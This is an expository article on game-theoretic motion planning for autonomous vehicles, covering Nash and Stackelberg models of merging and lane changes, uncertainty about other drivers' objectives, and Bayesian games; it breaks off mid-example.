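# Game-theoretic models of autonomous-vehicle interaction and the assumption that each vehicle knows the others' objectives

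## How a traffic interaction becomes a game, and what each vehicle is assumed to know

Game-theoretic planning is a family of methods for driving an autonomous vehicle among road users who react to it. When a car joins a motorway from a ramp, the driver behind the gap may brake to open it or speed up to close it, depending partly on how the joining car moves. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do, and a planner can use it to work out both vehicles' actions together. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) surveys the use of game theory on highways, ramps, roundabouts, junctions without traffic lights and racetracks.

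To predict how another driver will respond, the planner needs that driver's objective: how much a few seconds of delay matter, how small a gap is tolerable, and which lane the driver is heading for. A car on a public road does not have this knowledge, but the standard formulations assume it does. *LUCIDGames* (2020), which presents a method for adapting to other road users during the encounter, describes full knowledge of their objectives as a "strong assumption", and *Multi-Hypothesis Interactions in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (2020) counts it as a serious drawback of planning with games. Researchers accepted this drawback because planners that do not model the interaction as a game fail in a different way.

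### Predicting first, planning second

Most planners that take account of other cars still work in two steps, according to *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025). They forecast where every other car will go, then search for a path that keeps the ego vehicle (the one being planned for) clear of all the forecasts. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the other cars in this scheme as "unalterable moving obstacles". This does little harm on a quiet road, but in dense traffic the forecasts can block every way forward. The planner then stops the car or orders a needless evasive manoeuvre, where a human driver would have edged in and been given room. Roboticists call this the frozen (or freezing) robot problem.

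*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that better forecasts of people's movements are not enough to keep a robot from freezing in a crowd. Suppose a robot is crossing a room with n people in it, and its planner has a perfect forecast of each person's path. The planner picks the robot path f that minimises a cost c(f, z₁, …, zₙ), where z₁ to zₙ are the people's paths and c combines the length of the robot's route with penalties for collisions. Each extra person takes up more of the room, so the lowest achievable cost rises with n, and at some density no acceptable path remains and the robot freezes. Uncertain forecasts make this worse because they spread each person's possible positions over more of the floor. Sharper prediction therefore only raises the density at which the robot freezes. The calculation leaves out the fact that people walk differently when a robot moves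 towards them, just as they make room for one another.

Trautman tested whether a planner needs to model cooperation, using 488 runs among real people in a university dining hall. At densities near one person per square metre, a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that modelled it. Cars can't stop within a step as pedestrians can, so the ratio does not carry over to roads, but the argument for modelling cooperation still applies.

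For driving, the evidence comes from simulation. *ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021) simulated one car joining a motorway carrying three others, from 100 randomly varied starting positions. A conventional planner, which assumed that the other cars would continue in a straight line at constant speed, froze in 85% of the runs, finding no safe way in and waiting for all three to pass. The paper's game-theoretic planner, also called ALGAMES, merged between the cars in 96%. A constant-speed forecast is about the crudest there is, and the conventional planner would presumably have frozen less often with a better one. The traffic in the ALGAMES runs also appears to have moved according to the same game that the planner was solving, with cost functions the planner already had, so the 96% shows what joint planning gains when the model of the other drivers is right.

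The opposite mistake is to assume that everybody will give way. Trautman considered a model in which the crowd adapts to whatever path the robot picks, and rejected it as overaggressive and potentially dangerous. Fisac and colleagues similarly criticize planners that treat the human driver as purely reactive. Such planners expect the human to accommodate their plan fully and even to foresee it, which is hardly realistic more than a moment ahead. A game lets both sides adjust their plans, whereas each of these mistakes holds one side's plan fixed.

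### Players, costs and equilibria

The players in a driving game are the vehicles. Each has a set of actions, such as accelerations or whole manoeuvres, and a cost function (or objective) that it is modelled as minimising. This function is usually a weighted sum of terms for progress, comfort and safety. Some researchers instead use a utility or payoff that each player maximises, which is equivalent to minimising its negative.

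Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, offer a compact example, which they ran on one-tenth-scale cars at a crossing. The cost of car i is

Jᵢ = θ₁ · (speed error) + θ₂ · (effort) + θ₃ · (proximity).

Speed error is the squared relative gap between the car's speed and its desired speed. Effort is squared acceleration. Proximity is a smooth penalty that rises from near 0 to near 2 as the distance between the cars falls below a chosen safe distance. The planner sums each term over a 1.5-second prediction. The weights θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ determine how much speed a car gives up for a wider margin, and Kataria and colleagues use the same three for both cars. The planner needs the other car's cost function and uses a copy of its own, which is the simplest form of the knowledge assumption.

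A player's best response is the action that minimises its cost, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans in which every plan is a best response to the rest, so that no vehicle can lower its own cost by changing only its own plan. Write uᵢ* for the plan of player i and u₋ᵢ* for the plans of everyone else. The condition is then

Jᵢ(uᵢ*, u₋ᵢ*) ≤ Jᵢ(uᵢ, u₋ᵢ*)

for every player i and every alternative plan uᵢ. A generalised Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the plans open to each vehicle also depend on the others' plans, as they do when two cars share a constraint not to collide.

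In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits first, anticipating the best response of the other, the follower. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) matches Nash models to encounters where both sides adjust to each other, including merges, unprotected turns and roundabouts, and Stackelberg models to those with a clearer order of commitment. These categories overlap, since Lin and Tian list Stackelberg games among the usual models of ramp merging. To find a Nash equilibrium, a planner needs everyone's cost function. A Stackelberg leader needs the follower's cost function, but a follower who can see the leader's action needs only its own.

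Driving usually involves a series of choices, so in a trajectory game each player chooses a path and speed profile over the next few seconds. Planners usually solve the game repeatedly through receding-horizon planning, in which they plan some seconds ahead, carry out the first step, then plan again from the new situation. Le Cleac'h and colleagues updated a three-second plan for three cars an average of 69 times a second.

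### A merge in numbers

A simple example with two cars and two actions each shows how this works. Car M, the ego vehicle, is on a ramp and can go or wait. Car T, in the lane the ramp joins, can yield or hold its speed. The table gives invented costs, with M's first and T's second.

| | T yields | T holds |
|---|---|---|
| **M goes** | 1, 2 | 10, 10 |
| **M waits** | 4, 3 | 4, 0 |

If M goes and T slows down to open a gap, M incurs almost no penalty and T incurs some penalty for braking. If M goes and T holds, both must brake hard or worse, and each incurs a penalty of 10. If M waits, it incurs a penalty of 4 for lost time whatever T does. T then incurs a penalty of 3 if it slowed down and none if it drove on undisturbed.

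Go/yield is a Nash equilibrium because neither car gains by changing its action alone. M's cost would rise from 1 to 4 if it waited, and T's would rise from 2 to 10 if it held. Wait/hold is also an equilibrium, since M's cost would rise from 4 to 10 if it pulled out, and T's from 0 to 3 if it yielded. The other two cells are not equilibria. In go/hold, either car could lower its cost by backing down. In wait/yield, either could lower its cost by changing alone, M by going or T by holding.

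The game thus has two orderly equilibria, M in front and M behind. M prefers the first (1 against 4) and T the second (0 against 2). In a third, both cars choose at random, with M going 3 times in 11 and T yielding 2 times in 3, but then one encounter in 11 ends in go/hold. The two orderly equilibria also appear in a continuous version of a merge. When Le Cleac'h and colleagues started their solver on it from 20 random guesses, it settled on the same two patterns, with the merging car ahead of the other or behind it.

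Which car commits first determines which equilibrium results. Suppose M leads. If M goes, T's best response is to yield, and M's cost is 1. If M waits, T holds and M's cost is 4, so M goes. If T leads instead, it compares a cost of 2 for yielding (M then goes) with 0 for holding (M then waits), so it holds. Each car does better as leader, so which one leads matters as much as the costs do.

Two planners can both have the correct table and still fail to agree on the roles. If both act as leaders, M goes, T holds, and each incurs 10. If both act as followers, M waits for T while T slows down for M. In Kataria and colleagues' tests with small cars, two leaders collided, and two followers each stopped for the other. Two cars running the symmetric Nash planner from equal starting positions also stopped and stayed stopped. The two-leader case had seemed harmless in software, with one car recorded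 as yielding, but the cars' centres came within 0.023 metres of each other, which is too close to call safe.

Replanning can repair some of these mismatches. Le Cleac'h and colleagues had two simulated cars run ALGAMES independently, starting from very different initial guesses. Their initial predictions differed significantly in about a third of 100 runs. As the cars moved, one of the solutions often became physically impossible, and the mismatches fell to 2 in 100. Both planners had the right cost functions throughout, so choosing between equilibria is a separate problem from not knowing what the other driver wants.

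### A driver with other costs

If T's driver is in a hurry or cannot bear to let anyone in, yielding to a merging car might cost T 12 instead of 2. If M goes, holding still costs T 10, which is less than yielding. If M waits, holding costs 0 and yielding costs 3. Holding is now T's best action whatever M does, called a dominant action, so go/yield is no longer an equilibrium and only wait/hold remains.

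If M leads on the old assumption, it still goes, expecting a cost of 1 but incurring 10. Waiting would have given it a cost of 4. The aggressive driver also incurs 10, so neither vehicle benefits from the mistake. A planner that keeps replanning might notice that T is not braking and pull back in time, but the table describes the case in which it notices too late.

If M mistakes an ordinary driver for an aggressive one, it waits when it could have gone, and its cost is 4 instead of 1. This increase of 3 is smaller than the increase of 6 that results when M wrongly expects courtesy.

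Suppose M's planner cannot tell the two kinds of driver apart and assigns probability p to the aggressive one. An ordinary T would yield to an M that goes. Going then costs M, on average,

(1 − p) · 1 + p · 10 = 1 + 9p,

and waiting costs 4 for certain. Going is better only when 1 + 9p < 4, that is, when p is below 1/3. The threshold comes straight from the two errors, 3 / (3 + 6). A worse crash cost would push it down: with 100 in place of 10 for M in the go/hold cell, going would pay only when p is below 1/33. A planner with realistic collision costs and a little doubt about other drivers will wait a great deal, which is the frozen robot again by another route.

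The same arithmetic shows how much M would gain by learning T's kind before moving. M would then go in front of ordinary drivers and wait for aggressive ones, at an average cost of 1 + 3p. That is lower than the best M can do without knowing T's kind, by 6p when p is below 1/3 and by 3 − 3p when p is above it. The difference is largest at p = 1/3, where it equals 2 and where, without that knowledge, going and waiting have the same average cost.

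Wait/hold remains an equilibrium for every p. If both kinds of driver hold, M's best response is to wait, and if M waits, both kinds prefer to hold. So even a planner certain that it faces an ordinary driver can end up behind T, if it expects T to hold and T expects it to wait.

### Types, beliefs and common knowledge

The original table describes a game of complete information, in which all players' cost functions are common knowledge. For T's costs to be common knowledge, M must know them, T must know that M knows them, M must know that T knows this, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) with the first full philosophical analysis of the idea. The extra layers matter in the merge when the cars choose at the same moment. An ordinary T yields only if its driver expects M to go, and M goes only if its planner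 thinks T is probably ordinary, so T's decision depends on what its driver supposes M believes about T.

A game has incomplete information when at least one player does not know another's cost function. The economist John Harsanyi gave such games their standard treatment in a three-part paper of 1967–68, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. Harsanyi (1967) thought the theory had made little progress because of an apparent infinite regress, in which player 1 must form an expectation about player 2's payoffs, another about player 2's expectation of player 1's payoffs, and so on.

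Harsanyi avoided the regress by adding a lottery at the start of the game. Chance draws a type for each player. A type is all the private information about a player that bears on the game, including its payoff function and its beliefs about the others. Each player learns only its own type, but all of them know the probabilities of the draw. Each player uses those probabilities and its own type to form a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the other players' types, and minimises its expected cost under that belief. The lottery also determines the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs at every level, so they don't have to work through the levels one by one.

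In the merge, chance makes T aggressive with probability p and ordinary with probability 1 − p. T's driver sees which type T is, but M's planner does not. A strategy for T now specifies an action for each type. If p is below 1/3, the game has two equilibria in which neither vehicle randomises. In one, M goes, the ordinary T yields and the aggressive T holds. In the other, M waits and both types of T hold. If p is above 1/3, only the second remains. Harsanyi called such solutions Bayesian equilibrium points, and the games are now known as Bayesian games.

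Harsanyi's construction replaces the assumption that everyone knows the costs with the weaker assumption that everyone knows their probabilities, but it cannot supply the probability p itself. For most of the paper, Harsanyi assumed that the players' beliefs were "consistent", as if everyone had derived them from one shared distribution, and he extended the theory to inconsistent beliefs only later. Firms that have competed for years might plausibly share such a distribution, but two drivers who meet once at a ramp have less reason to. A planner that assumes one driver in ten is aggressive cannot be sure that the other driver assumes the same figure.

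### Not knowing a cost and not seeing a car

Uncertainty about a car's cost function is easy to confuse with uncertainty about where the car is. Harsanyi warned against a closely related confusion between incomplete information, where players are unsure of the rules of the game, including the payoffs, and imperfect information, where they are unsure of moves that players or chance have already made. Poker is a game of imperfect information because the cards are hidden but everyone knows what a winning hand is worth.

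Uncertainty about another vehicle's position and uncertainty about its objective have different remedies. If a lorry hides T from M's sensors, M's planner may have T's cost function exactly right and still not know whether T is ten metres back or forty. A better sensor or a radio link would help. If T is in plain view but its driver may be aggressive, measuring T's present position cannot show whether the driver is, though T's motion over the next second or two may give some evidence. *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (2022) treats the two separately in its opening example, where the ego vehicle has only partial observations of the surrounding cars and also does not know their preferred speed, target lane or driving style.

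The collision between the two small "leaders" belongs to the first kind. Both planners had the correct cost functions in the hardware runs, as they did in software. Kataria and colleagues attribute the different outcome to noisy estimates of position and speed, which can change the action the planner selects.

Uncertainty about which actions a vehicle can take reduces to uncertainty about its payoffs, so it is not a third kind of uncertainty. For example, M's planner may be unsure whether T can brake hard, because T may have worn tyres or a heavy trailer. Harsanyi showed that an action a player cannot take is equivalent to one with a payoff so low that the player would never choose it. For M's decision, a T that cannot yield and a T that will not yield are therefore the same type, and M should wait for either.

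## Leader and follower: merging and lane changing as Stackelberg games

Merging and lane changing seem to fit the Stackelberg model naturally, because a car that moves into a gap commits itself and the driver behind it then responds. A planner acting as the leader needs the follower's cost function. Researchers have written this function by hand, learned it from recorded driving, or assumed that the other driver's objectives are much the same as the ego vehicle's.

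### A search inside a search

The leader's calculation is easiest to follow in Kataria and colleagues' controller for small cars at a crossing, where each car chooses from a short list of accelerations and the planner can try every pair:

1. Take one of the leader's possible accelerations.
2. For each acceleration open to the follower, predict both cars' motion over the next 1.5 seconds and **compute the follower's cost**.
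3. Keep the follower's cheapest acceleration, which is its best response.
4. Compute the leader's cost if the follower responds in that way.
5. Repeat for the leader's other accelerations and choose the one with the lowest leader's cost.

With J_L and J_F for the two costs and u_L and u_F for the two actions, this is

BR(u_L) = the u_F that minimises J_F(u_L, u_F)

u_L* = the u_L that minimises J_L(u_L, BR(u_L)).

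In step 2, the planner uses the follower's cost function only to rank the follower's options, so an error matters only if it puts the wrong option first. In the merge example, T's cost of holding is 10 if M goes, so M would predict that T yields whether it put T's cost of yielding at 2, 5 or 9. The prediction would change only if that value were above 10, as with the aggressive driver.

In this controller, a car in the follower's role runs the same loops. It predicts the leader's choice instead of observing it, then returns its own best response, so it needs the leader's cost function as well as its own.

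### A follower written by hand

In *A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging*, Yoo and Langari (2020) developed work on merging that they began publishing in 2013. In their game, the merging car is the leader and the nearest competing car on the main road is the follower. Each can go left or straight on. For the merging car, going left means joining the main road, and for the other car it means changing lanes out of the way.

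Each driver maximises a utility in metres, the clear road ahead minus a penalty for a tight gap behind:

clear road = min(d_ahead, α(q) · d_sight)

penalty for moving left = D + v_closing · T(q) − d_behind

Here d_ahead is the distance to the next car in front, capped at how far the driver looks ahead. D is the space a lane change needs, v_closing is how fast the car behind in the target lane is catching up, and d_behind is the distance to that car. A merging car that stays on the ramp incurs a similar penalty, which grows as the lane runs out.

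The number q is the driver's aggressiveness, from 0 for completely cautious to 1 for completely aggressive. It determines how far ahead the driver looks and T, the number of seconds of closing the driver allows for. An aggressive driver has a short T and so accepts a small gap. If the car behind is closing at 10 km/h, or 2.8 metres per second, each extra second in T adds 2.8 metres to the gap the driver wants.

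When the follower has two equally good responses, the leader in Yoo and Langari's model assumes the follower will choose the one that is worse for the leader. In Kataria and colleagues' model, ties go in the leader's favour. If merging immediately is not the best move, Yoo and Langari's model predicts where the cars would be after the merging car speeds up or slows down, then solves the game again from there, possibly against a different rival.

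In the simulations, a car doing 70 km/h tried to join a road on which five others were doing 80 km/h. In one scenario, the normal and aggressive versions merged ahead of the competing car, while the cautious version slowed down and merged behind the traffic. In the second, the aggressive version took an earlier gap than the normal and cautious versions. The five cars on the main road held preset speeds and never changed lanes, so none of them could respond as a follower. The runs therefore show how q affects the merging car but do not test the prediction of how the other driver will react.

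Yoo and Langari then gave the main-road car its own game-theoretic driving model and varied both drivers' aggressiveness. They measured how much speed the main-road car lost and how far it moved sideways. With a very cautious main-road driver, both measures were lowest when the merging driver was normal and noticeably higher when the merging driver was very timid or very aggressive. An aggressive main-road driver lost little speed but sometimes changed lanes. These results are plausible, but Yoo and Langari did not compare the model with another planner or with recorded traffic, and they set q by hand.

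On a real ramp, the merging car would have to estimate q, as some later controllers do during the encounter. In *Impact of Sharing Driving Attitude Information*, Liu, Masoud and Zhu model lane changes as Stackelberg games in five cases, which differ in what each car knows or assumes about the other's driving attitude.

### A follower learned from driving

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, learned the follower's objective instead of writing it down. They describe a driver by a reward function, which is a cost function with the sign reversed. It is a weighted sum,

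R_H = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

and Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, explains where its parts come from. The designers choose the features φ by hand, such as distances to lane boundaries, road edges and other cars. The weights w come from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for weights that would explain how a person drove. The driving data came from a simulator. To allow for imperfect drivers, the method gives each possible action a probability proportional to e raised to its reward, so that people usually choose well but not always.

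The car then plans with the same nested search as before, with R_H in the inner loop. Steering and acceleration vary continuously, so it cannot try every pair of actions. Instead it keeps adjusting its plan in the direction that raises its own reward R_R. In Fisac and colleagues' notation, slightly adapted, that direction is

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) · (∂u_H*/∂u_R).

The term ∂R_R/∂u_R is the effect of the change in plan on the car's reward if the human carries on as before. The other term, the influence term, is the resulting shift in the human's best response u_H*, multiplied by the effect of that shift on the car's reward. The human's learned reward function determines the size of the shift.

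In a made-up example where each car chooses one number, the merging car cuts x metres into the space in front of a driver, who drops back b metres. The driver's cost is ½(x − b)² for the lost gap plus ½cb² for the nuisance of dropping back. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = x / (1 + c). A driver with c = 1 drops back half a metre for every metre taken, and a driver with c = 4 drops back a fifth of a metre. A planner that has learned c = 1 and meets a driver with c = 4 therefore predicts two and a half times as much room as the driver gives. Every error in c changes the prediction, whereas in the two-action merge an error has no effect until it crosses a threshold.

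The influence term produced behaviour nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a human driver to make the driver slow down, blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so the human would go first. For comparison, Sadigh and colleagues ran a planner that treated the human as a moving obstacle. It merged behind the human's car, whereas the game planner merged ahead and relied on the human to brake.

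In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report that planning with the learned reward is more efficient than treating the person as a moving obstacle. Real people drove the other car in their user study, and the results suggest that the planner could change what they did. This is a harder test than a simulated opponent with known payoffs, because the planner can't be given a person's true objective. But the participants watched an abstract top-down view, much like a video game. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) object that drivers in such a setting feel no danger, so they may respond differently than they would on a road.

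Siebinga and colleagues rebuilt Sadigh and colleagues' driver model and tested it on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They tried to fit a separate set of weights to each of 5,581 single lane changes to the left. The fitting failed for 2,302 of them (41%), apparently mostly because it moved toward weights that rewarded drivers for departing from their desired speed. They then ran each of the remaining 3,279 models in the situation it had been fitted to, with perfect knowledge of where the surrounding cars would go.

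| What the fitted model did | Share of 3,279 cases |
|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the human had | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

Even when the model's simulated driver changed lanes, it did so closer to a collision with the car in front than the human driver had. A planner with this model in its inner loop would often prepare for crashes that human drivers would avoid.

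Siebinga and colleagues call their test a best case for the model. That is true of the information they gave it but less true of the planning, because each fitted model planned only a fifth of a second ahead, about 6 metres at the average speed in the data. Some of the collisions may come from that short horizon, or from other simplifications in the rebuilt model, rather than from the form of the reward function. The test also measured the driver model alone, so it does not show how often using the model would cause problems for a car that replans.

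### Five seconds of strategy, half a second of tactics

Fisac and colleagues, including Sadigh, Sastry and Dragan from the 2016 paper, kept the leader and follower but let the human follower respond only to the car's current action, not its whole plan. They also split the problem in two to keep the computation manageable.

The strategic game covers five seconds in half-second steps on a straight two-lane road. It reduces the encounter to the distance between the cars along the road, their relative speed, and the autonomous car's position across the road. A finer version adds the human's position across the road. The planner divides these quantities into a grid, with about 74,000 cells in the simple version and 227,000 in the finer one, and works backwards from the end of the five seconds. For each action the car could take in each cell, it computes how good each possible response would be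 for the human, turns those values into probabilities, and averages the car's reward over them. Fisac and colleagues computed the resulting table of how much each situation is worth to the car in advance.

The tactical game models the vehicles' motion in detail but plans only half a second ahead. It also counts the strategic value of the situation the car would be in at the end of that time. The car can therefore accept a small loss now, such as pulling out from behind a slower vehicle, because the position beside that vehicle has a higher strategic value.

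Both games use the human's objective, one to compute response probabilities and the other to compute the human's best trajectory. For these tests, Fisac and colleagues gave the human an objective analogous to the car's, with terms for safety, progress and a preference for the left lane, rather than learning one. The human was a simulated driver that planned a short way ahead and could accurately predict what the autonomous car would do in the next half-second.

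The baseline was the tactical planner without the strategic table, and success meant finishing in front of the human:

| Scenario | Tactical planner alone | With the strategic game |
|---|---|---|
| Merge, starting ahead | Merged slowly | Merged quickly |
| Merge, starting behind | Passed but never merged | Passed and merged in front |
| Overtake from the same lane | Sped up, then braked and stayed behind | Overtook, with the simple grid |

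With the finer grid, the car first drove up close behind the human to pressure them to move, and would overtake on the other side if they did not. Its objective in these tests rewarded being ahead of the human and gave it a higher target speed, so the behaviour follows from what the designers asked for. However, in the overtaking run with the simple grid, it reached 39.94 metres per second, nearly 5 above its target. The baseline's "failures" to overtake were not unsafe.

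Fisac and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from planning five seconds ahead instead of half a second. They gave the tactical planner a two-second horizon and several starting guesses, which made it too slow to run in real time, and it still did not overtake. When they replaced the human with one who held a constant 24 metres per second, this planner kept predicting that the human would accelerate out of its way and had to brake abruptly.

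Fisac and colleagues also put the influence term back into the tactical planner. In the merge from behind, both versions of the car then cut in before they had finished passing and collided with the human. They attribute this to the assumption that a driver foresees the car's plan and makes way in advance. As far as the setup shows, the simulated human had the objective the planner expected, so a leader with the right cost function for the follower can still crash if it wrongly assumes the follower knows its plan.

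The car's behavior also depends on how much confidence is placed in its human model. In the strategic game, the probability of each human response is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the response's value to the human and β expresses confidence that people choose well. If one of two responses is better by 1, its probability is 73% when β is 1 and 57% when β is 0.3. The car overtook with β at 1 and stayed behind with β below 0.3. Lowering β is a crude way to account for the possibility that the assumed human objective is wrong, and it makes the car more cautious with everyone, including drivers whom the model describes well.

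Stefansson, Fisac and colleagues later applied the same two-level game to a platoon of autonomous trucks, with the nearest truck playing against a human-driven car in a driving simulator.

### Roles set by a switch

In all these models, the designers decide which car leads. Kataria and colleagues do this explicitly, with a setting in each controller that is 1 for the leader and 0 for the follower. Because both cars use the same cost weights, their tests show the effect of this setting.

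Two Nash controllers had left both cars standing from an equal start, but with one leader and one follower, the leader crossed and the follower yielded. A difference in position could also break the tie. One car also went first under the Nash controllers when the cars started 1.2 metres and 1.0 metre from the crossing. Assigning roles helps only if both cars use the same assignment, as the collision between two leaders showed.

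A Stackelberg leader can still yield. In a software test, Kataria and colleagues had the other car hold 0.4 metres per second without responding, which breaks the assumption that it minimises the expected cost. The ego vehicle yielded under both formulations. As a Stackelberg leader, it averaged 0.199 metres per second and came within 1.26 metres of the other car, measured between centres. Under Nash, it averaged 0.132 metres per second and stayed at least 2.29 metres away. The leader kept a smaller distance and moved faster, but it yielded because the predicted collision cost outweighed the delay. The ego vehicle also yielded on the hardware, where the controllers replanned 100 times a second. At these low speeds, frequent replanning gives a controller time to correct a wrong prediction.

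In another hardware test, the other car approached quickly and then braked. The leader went through once the way was clear, while the follower and the Nash car stayed where they were. So a car that takes the follower role needlessly can miss its chance to go even when nothing is in its way.

Computing time was not an obstacle at this scale. The Stackelberg controller took about 0.28 milliseconds per decision on average and 0.76 at most, well within the 10-millisecond control cycle. The Nash controller averaged about 0.04 milliseconds. These timings are for two cars that each hold one acceleration for the whole prediction. The hardware results include only one outcome for each configuration, so they do not establish a failure rate.

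Because nobody can set such a switch for someone else's car, *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) treats the leader and follower roles as uncertain, to be estimated during the merge.

### Whether real drivers take turns

Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, studied 11,879 interactions from six datasets of recorded traffic on motorways, junctions, roundabouts and city streets. They looked for turn-taking, as in a Stackelberg game, and simultaneous moves, as in a Nash game. An encounter counted as an interaction if the two cars were heading for the same space at about the same time and at least one clearly departed from its usual steadiness of speed. They dated each car's change of behaviour from when its speed differed from a reference by more than 0.3 metres per second for at least 0.4 seconds.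 They classed an interaction as concurrent if all the changes fell within 0.4 seconds of one another, and as sequential if they did not and both cars had changed.

Across datasets and types of interaction, 34–59% were concurrent and 34–55% sequential. In most of the rest, only one car changed its behaviour. The figures for merges alone are:

| Dataset | Merges | Concurrent | Sequential | Stable order, among sequential |
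|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | 225 | 59% | 37% | 87% |
| highD | 63 | 44% | 48% | 97% |
| inD | 92 | 54% | 45% | 81% |
| rounD | 258 | 51% | 45% | 96% |
| Waymo | 1,996 | 52% | 41% | 81% |
| nuPlan | 662 | 58% | 34% | 92% |

Concurrent merges outnumber sequential ones in every dataset but highD, which has the fewest merges. In 80–100% of sequential interactions of all types, the order was stable, meaning that it reversed fewer than twice during the encounter. Multiplying the last two columns of the table shows that between 31% and 46% of merges had the stable order that a leader-follower model implies. Such merges are common, but not common enough to justify fixing the roles in advance. Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2025), in *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control*, accordingly plan for neighbours who may be playing either a Nash or a Stackelberg strategy.

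The second driver to move may be reacting to something other than the first driver, so moving first does not establish who leads. Li and colleagues checked whether one car's change came with a new change in the other within two seconds. They found a response in about 41% of the directed pairs they could assess, ranging from 27% in the Waymo data to 48% in highD, and concluded that acting first does not necessarily bring a response.

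The 41% compares cars that responded with cars that had already changed their behaviour. It is not the chance that a driver reacts, because Li and colleagues left out pairs with no response. They also appear to have counted each encounter in both directions. If A slows and B then responds, A to B counts as a response, but B to A counts as A having already changed. The share would then be about half even if the second driver always responded. About 64% of the detected responses came within 0.4 seconds, which is quick for noticing another car's move and acting on it. Some of those drivers may have anticipated the move, or both drivers may have reacted to the same thing.

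Li and colleagues caution that the timing of visible behaviour does not establish drivers' utility functions, what they know, or how they decide. A driver who foresees a merge may slow down just as the merging car moves, so the encounter will look concurrent even though one driver was following the other. A clear order of moves also reveals little about costs. In the merge example, if M has gone first, T yields whenever yielding costs it less than 10. A recording of T braking is therefore equally consistent with a cost of 2 and a cost of 9, although a small increase would lead the driver with the higher cost to hold its speed.

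## Planning at the same time: Nash and generalised Nash trajectory games

In about half of the merges that Li and colleagues studied, both cars changed speed at almost the same moment, as in a Nash game. An early model of this kind, from traffic research, is Kita's (1999) *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*. Kita pointed out that many earlier studies considered only how main-road traffic affects the merging car. But drivers on the main road often change lanes to let a car in, so each car affects the other. Kita modelled this as a two-person game in which each driver forecasts the other's action and chooses their own best action. The game is non-zero-sum, meaning that one driver's gain need not be the other's loss. In *Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps*, Kita also used mixed strategies, in which a driver chooses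 each action with some probability.

Kita wanted to explain traffic and used videotaped merges as a case study. The *1998 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* on the project describes how the researchers tied each driver's payoff to the driving conditions and checked the model's predictions against recorded traffic. An analyst can compare assumed payoffs with a recording afterwards, but a planner needs the payoffs before the other driver has acted.

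### Each vehicle's problem

Kita's drivers choose between a few actions. In a trajectory game, vehicle i chooses a whole sequence of accelerations and steering movements, Uᵢ. Le Cleac'h and colleagues set out its problem in a form that, slightly simplified, is

minimise Jᵢ(X, Uᵢ)

subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) at every time step k,

and distance between i and j ≥ 2r at every time step, for every other vehicle j.

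X contains all the vehicles' positions, headings and speeds over the planning period. The first constraint contains the dynamics, which determine where the vehicles will be at the next step from where they are now and what they all do. The second represents each vehicle as a disc of radius r and prevents the discs from overlapping.

The distance constraint makes this a generalised Nash game, since a swerve that is allowed when the other car keeps left is forbidden when the other car keeps right. A car can accept the proximity penalty in Kataria and colleagues' cost function in exchange for a little more speed, but it cannot break the distance constraint, however much time that would save.

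In Le Cleac'h and colleagues' driving tests, the cost Jᵢ penalises control effort, closeness to other cars, and distance from a desired final state. To write down another car's cost, the planner therefore needs that car's target position and speed, as well as the weights on each term.

### Conditions for one car, stacked for all

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions describe the best plan for a single vehicle under constraints. Without constraints, the cost has zero slope at the best plan, so no small change in any direction lowers it. With constraints, some small changes may still lower the cost, but only by breaking a constraint. The conditions express this by attaching a number called a multiplier to each constraint. The multiplier works as a price: it is the rate at which the vehicle's cost would fall as the constraint loosened. For a constraint such as minimum distance, it is never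 negative, and it is zero when there is room to spare. At the best plan, the slope of the cost and the priced slopes of the constraints cancel out:

∇Jᵢ + μᵢ · ∇D + λᵢ · ∇C = 0.

D stands for the dynamics, with multipliers μᵢ, and C for the distance constraints, with multipliers λᵢ. The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to X and vehicle i's own controls.

To find a Nash equilibrium, the planner writes these conditions for every vehicle, holding the others' controls fixed each time, and solves them all together for the plans and the multipliers. With three cars, the stack contains ∇J₁, ∇J₂ and ∇J₃. A planner in car 1 that lacks J₂ and J₃ cannot write two of the three blocks. (The stacked equations also determine how the solution shifts when a cost weight changes, so methods that infer costs from motion can differentiate through the solver.)

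Solving the stacked conditions does not guarantee an equilibrium, because they are necessary but not sufficient. Collision avoidance splits the possible plans into separate families, such as passing ahead and passing behind, so a solution may be the best plan only among similar plans.

### Two cars at a crossing

Suppose two cars would both like to reach a crossing 5 seconds from now, but car 2 must arrive at least 2 seconds after car 1. If they arrive at t₁ and t₂, let their costs be

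J₁ = (t₁ − 5)² and J₂ = w(t₂ − 5)².

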